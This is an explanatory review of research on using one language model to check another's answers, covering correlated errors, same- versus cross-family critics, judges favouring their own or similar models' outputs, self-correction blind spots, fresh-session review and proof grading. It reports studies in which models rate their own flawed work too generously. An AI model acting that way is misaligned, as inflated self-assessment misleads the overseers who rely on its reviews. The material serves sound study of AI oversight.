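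Part of the explanation is that roughly half of the joint errors would have occurred even if the models' errors were independent, so a modest fall in correlation affects only the other half. The comparison was also slightly unfair to cross-family pairs, because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, cross-family pairing lowered the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and left it at 8.4% with logistic probes. The correlations were still lower across families, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers also required the two models to be of similar size.

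The joint error rate depended far more on which two models a team paired than on whether they came from the same family, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. Choosing the pair with the lowest error correlation could lead to more joint errors. On a set of simple factual claims, both models in the least correlated pair accepted the same 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On questions about short passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. As with the last critic in the earlier table, the least correlated pairs contained weaker readers, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

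Accuracy also seems to explain why mass-mean probes shared fewer errors than the models' direct yes-or-no answers. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their direct answers, compared with 9.1% according to the probes. The probes' errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for direct answers), so the improvement came from the probes being right more often.

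The models judged claims from fixed datasets, not another model's output, so the experiment doesn't measure how they perform as critics. Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it. They compared only pairs of different models, so the experiment can't show how much a different model from the same family improves on a second copy of the same model. The results are a good reason to doubt that changing families will do much by itself, but it would be a mistake to use the 8.9% figure to plan a live service.

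Estimating shared errors normally requires labels that identify false claims. Gorbett and colleagues offer a method that partly avoids this need. The handbook team could ask M and N to judge "Part-time staff qualify for the discount" and, separately, "Part-time staff do not qualify for the discount". If both models accept both statements, the team knows, without looking up the rule, that the models share at least one error. The check misses consistent errors, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. With an adjustment for the tendency to say yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in direct answers, depending on the dataset.

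### The same wrong answer

Two models that are wrong about a yes-or-no claim must give the same wrong answer. On other questions they can be wrong in different ways, and a critic can then reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, if the correct deadline is 10 days but the generator answers 12 and the critic's own answer is 14, the critic will reject the generator's answer. The error is dangerous when both models answer 12, because the critic will then accept it.

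In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

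Random choice is a weak baseline because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting, so even two students who had never met would agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on wrong answers, and a shared base architecture with another 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more.

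More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, six times the increase associated with sharing a developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increase was about five points, less than that associated with sharing a developer. If a team replaces a weak critic with a strong one, the critic may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be ones the generator also makes.

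Some of this agreement may reflect faulty test questions rather than shared errors. Bradley looked at 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. On six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, but they probably make up a larger share of the apparent errors of strong models, which get most of the sound questions right. This could explain some of the association between accuracy and agreement, though Kim and colleagues didn't test it.

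Kim and colleagues also show how shared errors can look like favouritism. They took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for marking all the others. Writing style and familiar wording can't affect this kind of marking, because it only compares one chosen option with another. The judges still overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They also underrated more accurate models, since they marked a correct answer wrong whenever their own was wrong. A judge would give itself full marks under this method. In a table of judges and candidates, the extra credit for models from the judge's own company would appear as an interaction, just as self-preference does.

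### Similarity and judges' scores

An ordinary error correlation ignores which wrong answer each model gives. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that takes it into account, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. In a simplified form, for questions with k options and models with accuracies a1 and a2, it is:

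```
chance agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) / (k − 1)
CAPA             = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options therefore count as nearly identical, even though their top choices differ.

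Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 70, only the first is right on 10, only the second is right on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. Their error correlation is 0.375 whichever wrong options they choose on those last 10. CAPA is 0.42 if they choose the same wrong option every time and 0.13 if they never do. In the second case, a critic that checked the other model's answers against its own would reject all ten.

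Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They had nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral lines mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. They measured each model's accuracy, and its CAPA with each judge, on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

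More accurate models tend to resemble strong judges because both are often right, so the raw relationship between similarity and scores proves little. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship after controlling for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three of the smaller judges, and all nine were statistically significant. Similarity thus accounted for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

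The control is imperfect because a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions is only a proxy for the quality of its written answers. Goel and colleagues also say they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable. They call the effect affinity bias, after interviewers' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves, but a judge with no preferences could produce the same pattern by accepting wrong answers that it would have given. Models with similar errors may also have similar writing styles, so preference and shared errors could both contribute.

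Like Kim and colleagues, the study found more overlap among more capable models. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy had higher CAPA with similarly accurate models from other developers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, using another company's model as the critic now offers less protection against shared errors than it used to.

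### Nine judges and about two votes

Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding more critics. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, and a judge was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

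Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For k judges with an average error correlation of r, it is:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges at this correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. For two judges, the formula gives 1.47 votes if they are from the same family (correlation 0.36) and 1.59 if they are from different families (correlation 0.26).

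All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so a team that trusted unanimous verdicts would have accepted those errors. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

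Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and models that all read a sentence more strictly than most people do would all be marked wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't make them more independent, and on the main test it raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

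Model family made little difference to how strongly the judges' errors correlated. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher for same-family pairs than for cross-family pairs, although the panel contained just two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The gap was larger, at 0.109, when the judges chose between two answers. On the main test, the three most correlated pairs were all cross-family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini would have been a less independent critic of Claude on this task than one OpenAI model would have been of the other.

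## Same weights or same conversation

When M approves its own miscounted deadline, the cause may be the misreading of "working days" described earlier, which comes from its weights. But M may also be able to spot the mistake and still miss it because the deadline appears in the conversation as its own earlier answer. A fresh session with the same model may fix this second problem, which comes from the context, while fixing the misreading requires another model or a clearer handbook.

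When a critic approves a wrong answer, the approval alone doesn't show whether the cause is shared weights or a shared conversation. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep the model and the error fixed and change only where the error appears.

### One error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the model. A researcher can insert an error into the model's part, and the model will carry on as if it had written it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used this to show models the same error in two places. One example gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. When this answer was in the model's own turn, the model stopped without correcting it. When the user's message contained both the question and the answer, the model replied that the answer was 2.

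Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it by comparing how often a model reaches the correct answer in each case:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn)
                 / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)
```

On trivial questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%.

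The main experiment covered 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. It used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted error, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from other models' solutions. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
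| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, though models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Among closed models, the average was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

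A model that corrects an error in a user's message must know how to correct it, so missing knowledge can't explain why it doesn't correct the same error in its own turn. The last column supports this, since adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the word doesn't identify the mistake.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 or more. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. How much a model's context matters therefore depends partly on its weights. A developer can reduce the blind spot through training, but a user has to change the context or choose another model.

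How "Wait" works is less clear. Tsui found a pattern in two small models' internal activity that distinguishes errors in the user's message from errors in the model's turn. Shifting Llama's activity towards the user pattern raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so Tsui concludes that it works by a mostly separate mechanism. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) disagrees with Tsui's emphasis, arguing that the role attached to the text matters most and "Wait" is incidental.

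### Errors the model doesn't recognise anywhere

A model can have a large blind spot and still fail to correct most errors when they are moved to the user's message. On the harder mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the correct answer 2.0% of the time with the error in its own turn and 18.1% with the error in the user's message. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model still failed on about 82% of the problems in the second case. The test can't show whether those failures came from missing knowledge or from something else, such as the prompt.

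Models have even more trouble correcting their own mistakes. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put each model's errors into a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and test, so they knew enough to catch at least that share. Such errors are probably concentrated where a model's knowledge is weakest, whereas a planted error can fall on something it knows well. In Tsui's published examples, the user's message contains only the problem and the wrong solution, so the models might have corrected more if explicitly asked to look for mistakes.

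The benchmark also differs from a review in the same conversation. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model has just read a finished answer and hasn't been asked to check it, so stopping is a natural way to continue. In a review, the user starts a new turn and asks for a check, for example with "Did you miss anything?" Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have written the text from the effect of starting a new turn. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of errors a same-conversation critic would miss.

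The benchmark also doesn't measure the harm adding "Wait" can do, because every item contains an error and a model that doubted everything would do well. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured this harm with a related technique. Four open models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the step where they first went wrong, their average stated confidence was still at least 95%. Replacing the stated confidence with 10% led the models to correct 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of these errors than a statement of 95% did. However, inserting the same doubt after correct steps lowered the share of problems they solved by as much as 22.8 points. A team that adds "Wait" to every answer may therefore lose some correct ones.

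### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did slightly better on school mathematics when the error was in its own turn (91.6%) than when it was not (88.9%). Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, reached the correct answer after 89.4% of errors in its own turn with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off.

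*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models by interrupting their reasoning and inserting a wrong step, an invented fact or unrelated text. The models usually recovered, often after expressing doubt with words such as "Wait". The strongest stayed above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between one wrong step and the next. When the researchers instead reworded the earlier reasoning in a more assertive style, the models expressed less doubt and made more mistakes. Because the test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, it shows that they can recover from a slip but not whether they can overcome a false belief.

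In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by inserting longer passages of reasoning that the models had not written for that question. When the passages were about an unrelated question, most models easily identified them as unhelpful if asked to assess them, but often continued them when they appeared in their own thinking, which looks like an effect of context. Other passages worked through the right question and reached a wrong answer. The models struggled to identify these even when asked to assess them, so a fresh session would probably not have helped much. Adding "But wait, let me think again" greatly improved accuracy after the wrong solutions, but it remained below what the models achieved by starting from scratch.

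### Judging finished work

A critic's job is closer to judging a finished answer than to recovering from an error while reasoning. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for real software problems and rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. The researchers ran the software's tests to see which fixes worked. A model rated its fix in the same response, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared in the user's message.

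The researchers measured how well GPT-5's ratings separated working fixes from failing ones among fixes it had written. They used the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated the fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. The drop came mostly from failing fixes, which GPT-5 rated too highly when they appeared as its own work.

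Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 fixes and still scored 0.99 when they appeared in Claude's own turn, so the layout of the conversation alone didn't harm the ratings. The bias arose when the model had written the fix and also saw it in its own turn. Here, either a fresh session or a different model would have removed it. The pattern didn't hold in some other tests, such as those on risky computer use, where models were also lenient towards actions they hadn't taken. The score of 0.99 also suggests that the failing fixes were easy to recognise, and a model might miss subtler bugs even in a fresh session.

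Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on the bias when it rated the security risk of code. A reasoning model may therefore correct itself well while writing and still be too generous when it reviews the result in the same conversation.

These findings also affect how a team should test a critic. If the handbook team tests M on stored answers by other authors, M may look reliable when it reviews them in a later turn, but then perform worse when it reviews its own answers in the live service.

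In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, telling a model who wrote a text affected its ratings much less than where the text appeared did. When insecure code appeared in a new conversation, saying that the model itself or another model had written it typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Labels mattered more in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where ten models rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. They gave sets labelled "your own selection" an average of about 4.9 and sets labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. Story ideas leave more room for taste than code does, which may explain the difference. Leaving the author out of a new session's prompt is an easy precaution in either case.

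### A fresh session for whole documents

Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested the fresh-session remedy on longer work. It used the 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. In one, a function counted Saturdays as business days, much like M's mistake. Claude reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for 360 review sessions.

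The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the usable runs. F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match planted errors.

| What the reviewer had | F1 score | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a fresh session | 28.6 | 27.1% |
| The finished piece and the original request, in a new session | 23.8 | 21.8% |
| The whole conversation | 27.1 | 28.3% |
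| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.7 | 22.7% |

The paper's first version, from March 2026, claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Its statistical tests used only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 and an ordinary review in the same conversation scored 25.7. In a later audit, Song found that the average gain over a single review in the same conversation was 1.5 points and not statistically significant.

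The fresh session's lead over a second review in the same conversation held up better, at about seven points. Context may not explain all of that lead, because the fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered its score, since the scoring program compared the model's findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

Claude still missed nearly three-quarters of the errors in a fresh session, which suggests that seeing the text as its own wasn't its main difficulty. The later study also found no clear sign that changing the context changed which errors Claude found, whereas the errors found overlapped less when the model changed. These results point towards the weights, but the experiment is a weak test of ownership because, according to Song's run logs, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, not in the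 conversation where it later reviewed the piece. Khullar and colleagues found the largest bias when models judged work they had just produced.

### What a fresh session leaves unchanged

A fresh session can remove the effect of ownership, but it doesn't change M's knowledge or training. M may still favour its own answers, as the judges in the medical study did even when all names were hidden.

The handbook team could find out which remedy it needs by collecting wrong answers that M approved in the original conversation and having M review each one several times, both there and in fresh sessions. The repeats guard against chance differences between attempts, and the set should again include some correct answers. If M often rejects an answer in fresh sessions but rarely in the original conversation, the context is probably causing the approvals. If M approves the Saturday deadline in every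 session, the team should try N or rewrite the handbook's definition of a working day.

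## Checking answers to problems: self, same-family and cross-family verification

Replacing M with N helps only if N catches wrong answers that M would accept. The most direct test uses problems with known answers and has each critic check its own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated models. In the largest study of this kind, from December 2025, 37 open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families solved problems from nine benchmarks and then judged the solutions. The prompt always described the critic as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, even when the answer was the critic's own.

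Sixteen of the 37 models are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The comparison of self, same-family and cross-family verification uses the other 21, which had further training in following instructions or reasoning. Each of the 21 served as both solver and critic.

### Verifier gain

The study's main measure is *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy:

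```
share of accepted answers that are right = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)
verifier gain                            = share of accepted answers that are right − a
```

Here a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and f is its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose M answers 90 of 100 handbook questions correctly, and compare three invented critics:

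| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Critic's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares all of M's errors | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Shares nearly all of them | 88 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 89% | 90.7% | 0.7 points |
| Shares few of them | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 97.3% | 7.3 points |

The first critic gives the right verdict 90% of the time, but its approval is uninformative because it approves everything. Although the third critic is less accurate, an answer it accepts is more likely to be correct. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 1 for the first critic and 4 for the third, so only the third critic's approval raises them, to 36 to 1.

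Verifier gain suits a system that can keep generating answers until the critic accepts one, and the study found that it predicted how much this improved results. It doesn't account for the 18 right answers that the third critic rejects. Such a system can simply generate another answer after each rejection, but these rejections matter more if a customer is waiting. Generating more answers can't fix an error that M makes every time, such as the Saturday deadline. Even a perfect critic can then only withhold the answer or pass the question to a person.

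### Who gains from whom

Verification helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the critic came from another family. Models that solved more problems were more accurate critics overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had produced. Both can be true because a strong solver has few wrong answers of its own to accept, as the first row of the table shows.

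To test whether similarity explained the pattern, the researchers took the three smallest post-trained models from each of four families and measured how similar their written solutions were. Critics accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across families. Across families, the gain was also smaller when the solutions were more similar, but within families it was too small to show a clear trend. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, though neither study varied similarity while holding ability constant.

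Reasoning training sharpened this contrast. The study compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which improved their solving accuracy by 8.2% and 35.4% on average. After post-training, both accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, even though they rejected fewer right answers. Both became much more useful for checking other families' answers, especially Qwen3.

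These averages cover different sets of solvers, however. Qwen3-32B checks one solver in self-verification, five in its own family and 15 outside it, including a Llama model with only a billion parameters. A critic can gain at most 10 points on a solver that is right 90% of the time, but up to 70 on one that is right 30% of the time. Weak solvers' mistakes are probably also easier to spot. A strong critic would therefore gain more from checking models outside its family than from checking itself, even if it treated all errors alike. The low gains within families are harder to explain this way, since the largest model in a family checks only smaller ones.

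The before-and-after comparison has a similar weakness, because post-training changes a model's answers as well as its judgement. A model that solves problems better has fewer and perhaps subtler mistakes to catch in its own answers. The improvement in checking other families' answers is more convincing, because those solvers didn't go through the same change.

The family labels are also loose. The study counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, and its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. Some cross-family pairs therefore contain related models. If relatedness lowers the gain, the study understates how much an unrelated critic would add.

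All 37 models have open weights and at most 72 billion parameters, and much stronger models have since appeared. Two newer models may have the same weakness. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro were poor at telling their own wrong programs from correct ones, and did better when judging other models' programs. This was a small follow-up that the paper presents as purely descriptive, so it doesn't show that authorship caused the difference.

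### Has the model already checked?

The December 2025 study also offers a less worrying explanation for why strong models gain little from checking themselves. Signs of self-checking appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its answer while solving the problem, a second check may find few remaining errors.

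These percentages come from a search for phrases such as "let me verify", "wait" and "mistake". Such phrases tend to accompany a check, but they are weak evidence of whether the check helped. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined that directly in *First Try Matters*. They gave mathematics problems to eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model that also appear in the larger study. They located each point in the reasoning where the model arrived at an answer, and compared that answer with the next one.

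Kang and colleagues count only the reasoning that follows a model's first complete answer. More than 90% of it confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first answer to the last. So these models had not already fixed most of their mistakes, although they may have caught some slips before the first complete answer.

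A narrower version of the explanation still holds, because a second check with the same weights may mostly repeat the first. But in that case the cause is a shared error, which a different critic might find.

Models can gain far more from self-checks when they have a way to test their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) followed ten agents working in a computer's command line, where they can run what they write. Their success rate rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete attempt and the final solution. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. Many wrong attempts still survived, and the study had no outside critic for comparison, so it's unclear how many of those another model would have caught.

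### The same wrong answers for every critic

A fairer comparison has every critic examine the same wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. They collected each model's wrong answers and had all six models check all of them in fresh sessions, without being told which model had written each answer. They then used a statistical model to remove the overall differences between critics and between generators, leaving the effect of each particular pairing of critic and generator.

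All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times those for comparable errors from other models. A critic that accepted half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. This is much stronger evidence than the averages over unequal partners, at least for small models and medical images.

The cause looks more like shared error than favouritism. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Hiding the answer from the critic therefore removes one source of bias but adds no new information. Over five rounds of checking and revision, the models corrected at most 5.9% of their initially wrong answers on any of the five datasets.

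A more specific check did help, even with the same model. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer and name a visible feature of the image that would distinguish the two. A fresh session then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer. However, in an early trial, this kind of check rejected 12.1% of the right answers that the critic had accepted, along with 23.9% of the wrong ones.

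*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared critics on mathematics problems, changing only the critic and keeping the prompt, the answers and the decision rule fixed. Small Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models answered each problem four times. When the answers differed, a critic examined them and could overrule the majority.

| Benchmark | Solver checks itself | gpt-oss-120b checks |
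|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −3.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Harder mathematics | −2.3 points | +5.9 points |
| Engineering entrance exam | −2.2 points | +3.5 points |

The self-check's loss in the bottom row could be due to chance. The ratio t/f explains most of the contrast. On school mathematics it was 1.6 for the self-checks and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model. Answers that three of the four attempts agreed on were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for lone answers. A critic needs a ratio of about 32 to justify choosing the lone answer over the majority answer, so a self-check with a ratio of 1.6 does harm whenever it overrules the majority.

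The solvers often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, payment for mowing a lawn started only after the fourth mowing. The solver quoted that condition word for word but still approved a solution that counted payment for every mowing.

The critic in this experiment differed from the solvers in family, size and reasoning training, and Agrawal and colleagues say they can't tell which difference mattered. A much larger Qwen model might have been just as good a critic for the small one. They also didn't test whether gpt-oss-120b would have done better by solving the original problems itself, which is the first thing a team with access to it should try.

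### When checking is easier than solving

A completed Sudoku grid is right if every row, column and box contains each digit once, and people who couldn't have solved the puzzle can still check that. Checking a recalled fact, however, takes the same knowledge as producing it.

In the December 2025 study, gains in all three pairings were highest for Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver chooses true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds. Gains were lower for common sense, social science and specialised science, where a critic mostly needs to know the answer, and for matrix multiplication, where checking a product usually means redoing much of the multiplication.

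Even easy checks require some skill. An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (2024), tested models on 288 small Sudoku puzzles. Some models improved their accuracy by 50% to 300% by checking their own solutions, a bigger improvement than in mathematics. The study suggests that smaller models may not reason well enough to benefit, perhaps because their training data contained little Sudoku checking.

Checking may also help with factual recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise the correct answer before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same gap on some real stock prices and basketball scores, which appear on the web often enough for a model to recognise but not to recall.

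However, the experimenters wrote the false statements in these tests. A model that rejects a basketball score someone else made up may still accept a wrong score it would have produced itself. The experiments also found that after further training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. If the handbook team trained M on the handbook and later trained it on a revised version, M might write correct answers and still approve outdated ones.

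### Judging an answer against a passage

The handbook team's task falls between Sudoku and recall, because M can read the relevant rule while it checks. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) tested this situation with two models on four benchmarks whose passages contain all the information needed. Each model answered a question from the passage and then judged its own answer against the same passage. On three of the four benchmarks, the models were better at answering than at judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

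A model that approved all its own answers would be as accurate at judging as at answering, so on those three benchmarks the critics gave more wrong verdicts than blanket approval would have. They could still have been useful, like the third critic in the invented example, which has the largest gain despite also being less accurate than blanket approval. The study's abstract doesn't give the false positive rates needed to determine whether they were.

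Bandyopadhyay offers an explanation based on attention, the internal weighting that controls how much each part of the text influences what the model writes next. When judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than when answering, and they gave the candidate answer hardly any. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the result suggests a simple precaution. The handbook team could make M quote the relevant rule before it gives a verdict, though the lawn-mowing case shows that this may not be enough.

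*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the opposite pattern in difficult mathematics. Three frontier models checked their own solutions step by step, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. They therefore did better than blanket approval. (On problems where most steps are wrong, so would a critic that rejected everything.)

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after practising it, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions. Bandyopadhyay found that training models to answer made them accept too many solutions, while training them to judge made their answers worse. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, so both results may be right. They suggest that a model won't necessarily check its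 own solutions poorly just because the same weights produced them.

### Grading proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, and one false step can invalidate pages of good work. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7, and then each model graded all three sets with the same reference solutions and marking schemes. The table gives each grader's average distance from the expert score, with its average over- or under-scoring in brackets:

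| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 (−0.37) | 0.78 (+0.31) | 0.99 (−0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 (−0.09) | 1.62 (+1.42) | 1.18 (+0.45) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 (+0.23) | 1.43 (+0.96) | 1.50 (+0.99) |

Each grader made its largest errors on its own proofs. Gemini and R1 scored their own proofs too high, while o3 scored its own too low. But o3 was still the most accurate grader on all three sets of proofs, including its own. A team using Gemini to write proofs could have halved its grading error by switching to o3 as the critic, whereas a team using o3 would not have reduced its error by switching to either of the other models.

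o3 seems harsh on its own proofs partly because it was the strictest grader overall and because the three graders together gave its proofs the lowest scores relative to the experts'. Subtracting each grader's average leniency and each proof set's average over-scoring from the table's figures leaves all three models slightly generous to their own proofs, by 0.18 points for o3, 0.36 for Gemini and 0.23 for R1. These differences are small and rest on only nine averages, so chance could account for some of them.

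Giving the grader the reference solution and marking scheme mattered more. Without them, R1's average error rose from 1.36 to 2.84 points and o3's from 0.96 to 1.68. The handbook team might likewise gain more from a worked answer to each common question than from a new critic.

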